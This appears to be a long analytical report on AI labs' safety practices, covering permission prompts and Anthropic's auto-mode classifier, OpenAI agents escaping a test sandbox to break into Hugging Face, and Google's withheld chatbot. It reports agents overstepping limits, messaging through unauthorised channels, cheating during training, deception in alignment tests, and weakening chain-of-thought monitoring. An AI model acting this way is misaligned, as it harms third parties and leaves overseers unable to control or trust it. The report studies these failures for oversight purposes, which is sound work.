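| Episode | Timing | Direction | Reasons published | Could an outsider have predicted it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's October 2024 changes | After it had broken the rules | Mostly looser | Yes, for each lapse | Partly; the missed deadline was clear, but the new rules were not |
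| Insider change, May 2025 | Eight days before it announced ASL-3 | Looser | Yes, briefly | No |
| Opus 4.6 survey, February 2026 | During the release decision | Avoided a stricter requirement | Yes, but not the full questionnaire | No |
| Policy rewrite, February 2026 | Before the old promise forced a pause | Looser on safeguards, stricter on reporting | Yes, in detail | Partly; earlier versions had warned of it |
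| Threshold edits, April and July 2026 | As automation of research increased | Harder to meet | Yes | No |
| OpenAI's reading, February 2026 | With the model's release | Fewer safeguards | Yes, briefly | No; the wording was ambiguous |

Whether a company published its reasons does little to separate these cases, because both companies gave some explanation each time. The insider change and OpenAI's reading look most like Goodharting, since each made compliance easier just as a particular model was coming out. The rewrite gave up the most, but it was a more honest revision, though possibly a more dangerous one, because Anthropic had warned that it might do this and explained itself at length. The tests help to judge whether a lab is being straightforward, but a straightforward lab can still choose a bad policy.

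The company made the decision in all six cases, so more committed engineers would not have been enough to prevent it. Under Anthropic's current policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

The survey would have been the easiest case to make more predictable. Five of 16 employees initially gave answers suggesting that the threshold had been crossed, but Anthropic had not said how many such answers would be enough. Before anyone answered, it could have published the question, the number required and the rules for follow-up.

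## Engineers who approve almost everything an AI agent asks

Many engineers at AI labs decide dozens of times a day whether to let a coding agent take its next step. Each of these is a much smaller safety decision than whether to release a model, which a lab decides only a few times a year. Coding agents are AI systems that can run commands and edit files as well as write text. Before an agent acts, the software may show a permission prompt asking the engineer to approve the action. Clicking "approve" without reading the prompt is token compliance.

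### What the prompts protect against

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to tidy up a project. The agent reads some files and proposes a command that deletes a folder. The software displays the command and runs it only if the engineer approves. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval by default before it ran commands or changed files.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. The agent may go further than the user wanted, mistake a shared resource for a private test copy, follow hostile instructions planted in a web page or file, or pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic said it did not currently see agents pursuing their own goals in practice, but its internal log contained examples of agents going too far. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches from a shared code repository. Another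 was told "cancel my job" and tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. A user who reads the approval prompt can easily catch this mistake, because they know which job they meant.

### What an approval rate can show

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company thought that many users were approving by reflex. Other users switched the prompts off, and a quarter of interactive sessions started without them. Switching them off is a workaround, although the product openly offers it. It is more honest than approving by reflex, because nobody will later mistake the session for a supervised one.

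Most commands are harmless, so an attentive engineer should approve most of them, and a high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examined nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built on its models, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude Code users also rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, so they did not approve everything out of habit. They may have been saving their attention for more important decisions.

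Experienced users seem to supervise differently from new ones. They let the agent run without any approvals in more than 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users. But they also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic suggested that they had stopped checking each step and were watching for trouble. Agents that run unchecked may also need more interruptions, so the figures don't show that watching for trouble is as safe as approving each step.

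### Ten harmful requests in 10,000

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests, ten of them harmful. A reviewer reads one in ten closely, chosen at random, and approves the rest unread. Even if the reviewer recognises every harmful request they read, they will catch one of the ten on average, and there is a 35% chance that they will catch none.

If the reviewer refuses only harmful requests and catches about one of the ten, they approve about 9,999 of the 10,000, or 99.99%. A perfect reviewer would refuse all ten and approve 9,990, or 99.9%. A manager could hardly tell the two apart by their approval rates, especially since users also refuse requests for ordinary reasons, such as preferring another way to fix a bug. At the real approval rate of 97%, users would refuse 300 requests, 30 times the number of harmful ones in the example.

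At 30 seconds each, reading all 10,000 prompts would take 83 hours, and reading a tenth of them would take just over eight. The reviewer could catch more harmful requests in the same eight hours by choosing which prompts to read. If they concentrated on commands that delete things or send data elsewhere, and eight of the ten harmful requests were among those, only two would pass.

Testing whether people are paying attention requires showing them a harmful request. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers working on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, though approving it did no damage. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused, which is close to the rate expected from the imaginary reviewer who reads one prompt in ten.

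The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline fits the idea of a compliance budget, but it could also occur if the people who click fastest are the ones who reach the fiftieth prompt. The testers were not working on their own projects, and an engineer whose own database is at risk might read more carefully. However, the testers knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and most still approved the dangerous command.

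Engineers who approve requests without reading them are only partly to blame. The company that designed the prompts chose to ask for dozens or hundreds of decisions a day, nearly all about harmless commands. Engineers can't read that many closely and still finish their work.

### A classifier in place of the click

Anthropic's replacement, auto mode, allows edits inside the project folder, which the engineer can review later, and actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file. It sends most other actions to a classifier, an AI model that decides whether each one can go ahead by comparing it with a list of dangerous types of action and with what the engineer asked for. The classifier's fast first stage errs towards blocking, and a slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first has flagged.

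If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking a person. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans.

In tests Anthropic published in March, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by agents that the company's staff were using. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. It also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. Later, in the study with the paid testers, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands.

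The table applies these rates to the ten harmful requests.

| Who checks the requests | Share of harmful requests missed | Harmful requests that pass, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer who reads every prompt closely | 0% (assumed) | 0 |
| Engineer who reads one in ten | 90% (assumed) | 9 |
| Anthropic's paid testers | 86.4% | 8.6 |
| Classifier, on 52 real cases | 17% | 1.7 |
| Classifier, on the testers' dangerous commands | 11% | 1.1 |

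The classifier would also block about 40 of the 9,990 harmless requests, which does little harm if the agent can find another way to do the task. Anthropic could have made the classifier stricter. The first stage alone missed only 6.6% of the dangerous actions, but it also blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones, which would mean about 850 false alarms in the example. Adding the second stage removed nearly all of these false alarms but let more dangerous actions through. The company, rather than an individual engineer, decided how much risk to accept in exchange for fewer interruptions.

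The classifier's main advantage over a tired person is that it works equally well throughout a long session. It blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only six that it allowed. Asking inattentive people as well would have raised the number of commands caught only from 937 to 943 of the 1,053.

Anthropic found a similar pattern in real use when it examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged and used an AI model to grade the harm. The agent took a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where people approved actions themselves, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to prefer auto mode, which lets its agents work longer without stopping.

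Anthropic said that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for an engineer who really does read every prompt, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The classifier has to infer what a vague instruction meant, which the engineer already knows. Reading the prompts also shows the engineer what the agent is doing, which may help them notice a mistake that no single command reveals.

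Auto mode is also the default for Anthropic's staff. In one long session there, it stopped an agent from deleting jobs that were training models on hundreds of AI chips. Staff were already intervening less often before Anthropic introduced auto mode. Between August and December 2025, their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start running on a small scale without human knowledge or permission.

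### Code review at twice the speed

Code review puts a similar demand on people's attention. Before a change goes into a company's shared code, another engineer normally reads it and approves it or asks for corrections. Agents let engineers produce changes much faster, but reviewers read at the same speed as before.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of changes each of them merged into the shared code. By April 2026 the average active developer was proposing 44.3 changes a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The company labelled about 90% of the changes as AI-written.

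A target like this is easy to game, since a developer can double the count by cutting each change in two. The researchers checked for this and found that the median change had grown from 35 lines to 61, and that very small changes had become less common. Developers were also adding more features and fixing more bugs, instead of padding the count with routine maintenance. These checks don't measure how valuable the extra code was, but they make it unlikely that developers were simply gaming the target.

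Human review did not keep up with the number of changes, which roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, leaving each reviewer with about twice as many to handle. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The number of changes without human review rose about ninefold. In early 2025, about 11 of every 100 changes had none. By the end of the period, the company was making about 310 changes for every 100 it had made before, and about 99 of those 310 had no human review.

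Those figures suggest that review was becoming a formality, but other results count against this. If reviewers had been letting much more bad code through, developers should have had to undo more of it, yet the share of changes that reversed earlier ones fell slightly. Developers who submitted AI-written changes were also no more likely to follow up with a bug fix than with a new feature. An approval without a comment can come from a careful reviewer who found nothing wrong, just as an approved prompt can come from an engineer who read it.

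Reviewers don't seem to have approved AI-written code without scrutiny either. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, people were about as likely to review the AI-written changes as the others. Reviewers left about 9% more comments on the AI-written changes, which took about 20% longer to go from first review to approval. Human review became less common across all the company's code, partly because the company moved the work to software. Automated review grew from about 19% of changes to 84%, and late in the study the company began letting software approve some changes, so engineers whose changes were approved that way were following company procedure.

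The steady share of reversals is reassuring but limited evidence. Developers reverse a change only after somebody notices a fault and decides that reversal is the best remedy. The measure can miss outages, hidden defects and code that nobody will understand in two years. He and colleagues therefore ruled out a sudden drop in quality but not a slow one. At an AI lab, a mistake in the code for a safety test might never affect a customer, so nobody would hurry to reverse it.

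Public code shows a weaker version of the same trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects from 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with traces of AI. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests it came mostly from a few people who submitted very many changes.

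### When AI writes most of a lab's code

Anthropic has gone further than the company in the study. Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), which is based on the company's stock market filing. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed on average more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Useful work grew by less than the number of lines, but anyone checking the code still has to read them all. An engineer who spent 20 minutes a day in 2024 reading a colleague's new code would need 15 hours a day to read 45 times as much at the same pace.

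Anthropic has an automated reviewer that reads proposed changes before they join the shared code. *When AI builds itself* reports a retrospective test in which this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chatbot website. Human engineers had missed those bugs, so the automated reviewer can be useful even where people do read the code. The company also warned that human review would hold up AI development if people could not read code as fast as Claude wrote it.

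A lab in that position has to choose which changes people will read. He and his colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes may go through without human review. They also recommend setting targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, alongside any target for output. Otherwise each reviewer decides alone what to read, under pressure to clear the queue.

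## OpenAI's unmonitored tests and the Hugging Face breach

An automated monitor can read far more of an agent's work than a tired engineer can, but only where the company has switched it on. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. Agents running on those models left the closed environment meant to contain them and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. They obtained some of the company's internal data. OpenAI had not turned on its chain-of-thought monitoring, which checks models' reasoning for signs of trouble, for these tests.

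Nobody told the agents to do this, so the models' behaviour is part of the explanation. But OpenAI's staff had noticed parts of that behaviour over the previous six weeks, and each time the work either continued or soon restarted.

### Six weeks of warnings

Most of this history comes from OpenAI's own accounts, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) and a longer technical report, both published on 26 August. The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI check the main findings.

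| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent exchanging messages through an unauthorised channel, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | The activity continued |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents in a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of a shared internal service | They opened a security incident, took the service offline and began repairs |
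| 7 July | The repairs were in place | They restarted the tests |
| 11–13 July | Nothing, while agents broke into Hugging Face | The tests continued |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | Staff investigated and began stopping the tests |
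| 20 July | Staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | They contacted Hugging Face and recognised the link |
| 21 July | | OpenAI announced its involvement |

The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* concludes that the company "knew in late May". A team knew, but OpenAI says the leaders who ran the July response were unaware of the agents' messages or did not understand what they meant. In August, the company was still examining how this had happened.

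Ignorance is a weaker excuse for the decision of 27 June, because the responders knew roughly what was going on. They had traced the alert to the hacking test and found the agents' messages, but the on-call staff still advised letting the test run. OpenAI's report does not give their reasons. An alert that would alarm a security team elsewhere may have looked normal to them because staff had asked the model to attack things.

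OpenAI's staff may also have seen models escape before. The Decoder reports that an OpenAI employee told TIME that "models have broken out of sandboxes before" (sandboxes are the isolated computers used for tests) and that the company always tried to fix the weakness. If earlier escapes had ended harmlessly, this one would have looked routine, much as uneventful days reassured the staff of the biology laboratory.

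In early July, staff interrupted the tests but treated the problem as a software fault. They closed the vulnerability the agents had used, told the supplier about it and restarted the tests two days after opening the incident. Mowshowitz points out in *What Happened* that OpenAI continued with the same models, which had trained while the unauthorised channel was open. By 8 July, agents had found another way to exchange messages and reach the internet.

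OpenAI now accepts that such behaviour does not always fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incident. The known hole was gone by 7 July, which is what a security engineer would check, but a safety researcher would have asked why the models had looked for it and would have had reason to expect them to look again.

Hugging Face found the break-in before OpenAI did. OpenAI was worried about its own data when it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July. An alert led OpenAI's staff to the agents two days later, eight days after the break-in began.

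### Which safeguards were off, and why

OpenAI had deliberately removed some protections, Fortune (2026) reported soon after the breach. Its public products have filters that block dangerous hacking requests. Measuring how well a model can hack requires removing these filters, because a model that refuses every task scores zero however skilled it is. OpenAI uses the score to decide which safeguards a model needs at release, so removing the filters served a safety purpose.

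The tests also ran without the standing instructions that OpenAI gives its commercial models, or the second AI model that reviews risky actions in its coding agent. After the breach, OpenAI built a test to measure how often models attacked infrastructure they were not supposed to touch. With ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software in place, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold. Even rare attacks could matter, because in July the agents shared their discoveries with one another.

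The lack of monitoring is harder to justify. Chain-of-thought monitoring raises alarms but doesn't block anything, so it wouldn't have affected the score unless somebody had to stop the run. OpenAI already used it on many large training runs and on most of its employees' work with coding agents. OpenAI says it had historically concentrated on internal coding, not research.

According to The Decoder, four people familiar with OpenAI's training procedures told Reuters that models under evaluation ran on a separate system that OpenAI did not monitor by default. They said the company often ran several evaluations at once, which moved so fast and produced so much data that employees sometimes struggled to keep up. The cost of the computing power needed for monitoring may also have been a factor, but that is a guess.

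OpenAI monitored a coding assistant fixing an employee's bug more closely than a model it had asked to hack and freed from its usual restraints. OpenAI had a good reason to remove the filters, but removing them made the remaining safeguards more important, and someone should have been required to list those safeguards before the test began.

Whoever approved the test could also have examined its tasks more closely. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some tasks may have had no solution. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the breach. OpenAI says that its agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that looked impossible, and that some tried riskier methods the longer they worked. In a later review, OpenAI also found that cheating had increased during the training of the model mainly responsible for the breach, and that the training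 had sometimes rewarded cheating.

### What a day's warning would have been worth

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring system it was using in August would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. If that is right, the company had most or all of the tools it needed to prevent the breach but had not connected them to the tests.

However, the estimate applies to the August system. OpenAI added automatic paging after the breach, and its researchers used hindsight to improve the review monitors' ability to recognise this sort of behaviour. The monitors in early July might have been slower, or might have flagged the activity in a log that nobody read until the following week.

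A warning also helps only if people act on it. A day is enough time to stop a test, but staff let the test run despite an alert from an ordinary security tool on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. More monitoring would have given them a clearer picture, since the agents wrote openly in their reasoning about what they were doing, and some even questioned whether they had permission. But more monitoring alone would not have settled who had to act on a warning.

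### The employees who warned executives

Months before the breach, two employees emailed top executives to say that the newest models were not being monitored appropriately during tests, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) in The New York Times, whose reporters saw the messages. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The workers, who spoke anonymously, said the company added no further security measures (Business Standard, 2026).

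The newspaper's word "ignored" isn't quite right, because the executives did reply. They reportedly said there was no time, without claiming that the monitoring was good enough or that the danger was imaginary. OpenAI made the same choice to save time when it squeezed its tests of GPT-4o into a week, except that here it went ahead with the tests and compromised the protection around them.

Without the full exchange, outsiders can't tell which tests the employees meant, what they asked for or whether anyone came back to the subject later. OpenAI replied that it was committed to safety and acted promptly on reported problems, if the automated summary attached to the Straits Times' reprint is accurate. But independent security researchers told the newspaper that the company at first disregarded their reports of flaws that let them, among other things, read OpenAI employees' internal communications.

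Before the breach, two people named the weakness that OpenAI's own investigation later found, and they told people with the power to fix it. Their warning is therefore stronger evidence than the vague worries that almost any organisation can find after a disaster. To learn from a warning like this, a lab would have to record who rejected it and why, so that it reviews the decision when the models improve.

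### The new rules

OpenAI's main new rule makes chain-of-thought monitoring mandatory for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which a model can use tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the breach. For its stronger Astra models, the rule covers any work with tools.

The most serious alerts now page staff at any hour, and those staff may end the experiment. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It is also working on software that would end a test if nobody answers the page.

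On 27 June, someone who wanted to stop the test had to justify stopping it. The 30-minute rule shifts that burden to whoever wants to continue, who has half an hour to find a reason. This also protects the person on call, who no longer has to justify an interruption to colleagues whose work it delays.

Whether the rule would have changed the outcome in June depends on what counts as a false alarm. The responders' explanation for the alert was that a hacking test was running. A person in a hurry could treat that as proof of a false alarm, even though the agents were doing something nobody had authorised. OpenAI was developing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, with a response for each level of severity. If the list includes unauthorised contact between agents, staff must escalate it even when they have an innocent-sounding explanation.

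The number of false alarms also matters. If the monitors read 100,000 runs a week and wrongly raised a severe alert on one in every 1,000, staff would get 100 false pages a week, and spending half an hour on each would take 50 hours. They would soon learn to dismiss pages as quickly as Claude Code's users approved prompts. With one false alert in every 100,000 runs, they would get a single false page a week and could take it seriously. But a monitor tuned to raise so few false alerts will also miss more real trouble.

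OpenAI also promised clearer rules on which teams must respond to an incident, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. These rules are directly relevant to what happened on 7 July, when the tests resumed before the company understood what the agents had been doing. In August, some of this was still only planned, and the rules can be shown to work only when someone uses the authority they give to refuse a senior person.

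OpenAI could monitor every run, as the rule requires, and still catch less misbehaviour each year. Monitoring works only if models write down their reasoning in a form that a monitor can follow, and Korbak and colleagues, who worked on this at OpenAI, say that this is becoming less reliable. One of them had been investigating why the Astra models' reasoning had become harder to monitor. To find out whether its monitors were catching less, the company would have to plant known misbehaviour in some runs and count how much of it they found.

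OpenAI says its response brought "significant cost and delays to frontier research". Besides the two-week halt in reinforcement learning, the company moved staff from other work to security and safety and shut down the research model that had driven the breach. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also delayed the release of Astra, its next major model. Astra had not taken part in the breach, but another model from the same family had used access that earlier agents left behind in OpenAI's own systems. Extending the existing monitors to the tests in the spring would almost certainly have cost less.

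### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's internal tests stopped a model's release in September. The company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Journal reported problems with deception and with staying within the tasks that users had authorised.

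Staff received invitations to the GPT-4o launch party before testing began. This time, OpenAI based the launch date on the test result and gave up a launch that was only weeks away, even though it had already paid to train the model.

It is a real success, but outside scrutiny made the decision easier. The faults resembled those behind the breach two months earlier, Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena, and other states had asked it to preserve documents. An executive who then released a model known to stray beyond its authorised tasks would have struggled to defend the decision. The gate has not yet been tested on a fault unknown outside the company, at a time when there is no such scrutiny.

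The reports also leave unclear how far the model fell short and who could have overruled the result. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its safety group's advice, so the gate held because they accepted the finding. This is better evidence of their attitude in September 2026 than of a procedure that would bind different leaders, or the same ones under more pressure.

### A resignation

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and explained why in an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October. He wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI moved from one launch to the next too quickly to take enough care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). After three and a half years there, he was one of OpenAI's longest-serving employees.

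He mainly criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which a company releases a system, looks for problems and improves the safeguards. He called this trial and error and said it "guarantees periodic failures", whose scale grows with the systems' abilities (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He wanted the standards of a nuclear power plant, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (quoted in Chen, *Former OpenAI Employee Says AI Should Be Regulated Like Nuclear Power Plants*, 2026). OpenAI answered that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

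The arithmetic supports Robinson once failures become serious. If each launch had a 5% chance of a bad failure, a company that made 12 launches would have a 46% chance of at least one. The company could accept that risk if a failure meant an embarrassing answer that engineers corrected the same afternoon, but not if it meant a break-in at another company or something worse. OpenAI could correctly reply that real use reveals faults that no amount of planning would find, which is why many software companies work this way, but that reply assumes the first failure is small enough to learn from.

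Robinson pointed to the Hugging Face breach, but it only partly supports his argument. More care at launch would not have prevented it, because it happened during an internal test and the model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. It strongly supports his broader complaint that the company finds its weaknesses when something goes wrong, since most of the new rules date from after the breach.

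Robinson also called the company's culture "broken", describing a pace set by leadership that leaves even engineers who believe in the checks too little time to do them. Persuading more engineers that the checks matter would address Arnold's worry about those who think they are pointless, but not Robinson's complaint.

### Three dismissals

OpenAI also fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, safety researchers it accused of mishandling sensitive information. The Wall Street Journal reported the firings on 1 October. On 9 October, after the three had published their open letter, OpenAI spoke of a "significant breach of trust" and said the firings were not about their raising safety concerns, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

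Korbak and Balesni had both helped investigate the breach. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which was independently examining the models' behaviour at OpenAI's request. He says OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct by the three, including several clear violations of its information policies, but it did not give details or connect the dismissals with METR or the breach.

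Wang says the company accused her of opening an executive's email. By her account, she had access for recruiting and asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department failed to do so and she kept receiving the messages. She says she opened a sensitive one by accident and told the executive within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. Korbak and colleagues say he discussed this work with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. All three deny leaking information to the press about the design of new models.

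Neither side has shown enough for an outsider to decide between them. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish because doing so would expose the information it wanted to protect or be unfair to the people it dismissed. The researchers' explanations are specific and could be checked against messages and access records, but the researchers are defending themselves.

The researchers say that the investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was writing its policies on outside contact while the work was going on. If so, it would be hard to say whether Korbak evaded a procedure or acted before there was one, the same uncertainty as with xAI's first prompt change. The researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups, and to honour Sam Altman's promise of 12 September to give independent evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's.

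Whatever the reasons for the dismissals, they came at a bad time for the new rules. OpenAI had just begun relying more on staff to report odd behaviour early and to stop a colleague's run on incomplete evidence. Wang told the remaining staff that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next". An engineer who believes that may wait for complete evidence before acting. OpenAI could reduce this hesitation by explaining what conduct led to the dismissals, even without saying who had done what.

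### An exemption that the schedule kept alive

The explanation that people evaded safety procedures because they doubted the danger fits this case worst. Nobody seems to have switched off a required monitor, faked a result or hidden the tests from a manager. The employees who saw the gap wrote to executives about it. Many of their colleagues were also concerned, since 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. The petition doesn't show how many of them would have stopped a test on an ordinary day in June.

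The on-call staff who let the test continue on 27 June fit Arnold's description most closely. They may have underestimated the risk, as people do when earlier alarms turned out not to matter. But the company had left the decision to their judgement, with no rule for when an alarm should stop a test, and they made it openly.

Schedule pressure explains more. If the New York Times is right, it is why executives turned down two employees who asked for better monitoring. But it does not explain why OpenAI monitored its coding agents and not its hacking tests. There is also no evidence that a launch date determined the decisions of 27 June or 7 July, and the model that did most of the damage had no launch date.

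That original gap in monitoring came from an old exemption. OpenAI relied on the closed environment to contain its tests, with controls that it says reflected its "understanding of the threat at the time". Leaving the tests unmonitored posed little risk while models were too weak to get out, but the exemption remained as the models improved. By May 2026, some people had seen direct evidence that the environment no longer contained the models, but they weren't the ones who decided what to monitor.

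The exemption is therefore the best explanation, although two employees did try to revisit it and executives reportedly chose to keep to the schedule instead. That makes the failure a company decision rather than an engineer's workaround. This conclusion would change if OpenAI's records showed that someone had proposed monitoring these tests from the start and managers had refused in order to save time, because the schedule would then have created the gap in monitoring as well as kept it open.

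An auditor who visited OpenAI on 7 July and checked only whether staff were following the rules would not have reported the missing monitors.

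## Researchers who left Google to launch the chatbot it held back

Arnold warned that researchers who disagree with a lab's caution can take their knowledge to a company with fewer restrictions. What happened at Google looks like a clear example. For several years Google refused to release a chatbot that its researchers had built. In 2021 the two who had pushed hardest for a release, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, left and founded Character.AI, which lets people talk to chatbots that play fictional or famous characters. But the two had other reasons to leave, and many other researchers have moved towards labs with a more cautious reputation.

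### Meena and LaMDA

De Freitas began the chatbot, called Meena, as a side project while he was an engineer at YouTube. *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* (Adiwardana and Luong, 2020), which De Freitas published under the name Adiwardana, introduced it as a program that could talk about virtually any subject. In Google's test of how sensible and specific a chatbot's replies were, Meena scored 79%, compared with 56% for a prize-winning rival and 86% for people. According to MIT Technology Review, Google said it would not offer a public demo until it had vetted the model for safety and bias.

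The team wanted at least a limited release. According to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a reprint of a 2023 Wall Street Journal report, Google's leaders rejected the proposal because the chatbot did not meet the company's safety and fairness principles. Shazeer, who had helped invent the Transformer design used in most of today's language models, then joined the project, and the team renamed it LaMDA.

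Shazeer and De Freitas asked Google to give outside researchers access to the chatbot, build it into the company's voice assistant and offer a public demo. The voice assistant's team ran some experiments, but executives would not approve a demo. When the two prepared to leave, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asked them to stay and keep working on LaMDA, without promising to release it. They left in late 2021.

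The two researchers asked for permission to release the chatbot, but executives refused and kept it inside Google. Neither researcher seems to have evaded a procedure. The refusal no longer applied to them once they worked somewhere else.

### Caution, reputation and money

Google had commercial as well as ethical reasons to hold the chatbot back. Current and former employees said executives feared that a public demo could damage the company's reputation and its search advertising, which brought in most of its parent company's $283 billion revenue in 2022. Staff remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had goaded in 2016 into supporting Hitler. Shazeer said in 2023 that large companies worried about launching something that could say anything, and weighed the possible losses against the possible gains.

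These motives are hard to separate when both favor caution, since a hateful reply would hurt users and embarrass Google. They diverged after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and holding back became a commercial disadvantage. Insurance Journal's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) reports that senior leaders declared a "code red" that December and accepted more risk. Employees said that leaders expected the public to forgive faults in products labeled "experiments". Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told the group responsible for the company's principles that some compromises might be necessary. Engineers still had to score 100% on child safety before a release, but perhaps not in other areas.

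A competitor's launch would have been a poor reason for Google to relax its standards if it had worried only about harm to users. But it kept the strictest standard for children, so its caution was not only about reputation. Google also said it had improved LaMDA's safety and accuracy over the years, which could justify a release in 2023 that would have been premature in 2020.

The researchers' motives were mixed too. They told colleagues they were frustrated that they could not release their chatbot, and Shazeer criticised Google for being too cautious, according to Fast Company. He also said they had decided they would "probably have more luck launching stuff as a startup". Founders of a successful startup can become very rich, although neither of them gave that as the reason.

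The researchers would probably have been just as frustrated if Google had refused to release the chatbot purely to protect its advertising. Other researchers left Google in 2023 because it had restricted what they could publish, according to *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*, and those restrictions had little to do with safety. Both episodes suggest that researchers leave when an employer keeps their work from the public, whatever its reason. Safety rules that delay a release may therefore drive researchers away, but these episodes provide little evidence about rules that don't delay it, such as requiring a second reader for prompt changes.

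### What the launch led to

Character.AI opened to the public in September 2022. The following year, investors led by the firm a16z put in $150 million at a valuation of $1 billion. In 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion to license the company's technology and to rehire Shazeer, De Freitas and some of their team. Shazeer, who became a leader of Google's Gemini models, said bringing the technology back was "the right thing to do".

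Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who had become closely attached to a Character.AI chatbot, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that autumn. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, Garcia (2025) told a US Senate subcommittee that the chatbot had engaged her son in sexual role-play and falsely claimed to be a licensed psychotherapist. She said that when he confided suicidal thoughts, it never told him to talk to a person who could help, and that the platform had no way to alert an adult. She also said the company had marketed the app as safe for children aged 12 and over, and quoted Shazeer saying in 2023 that he had wanted to "build this thing and launch as fast as we can".

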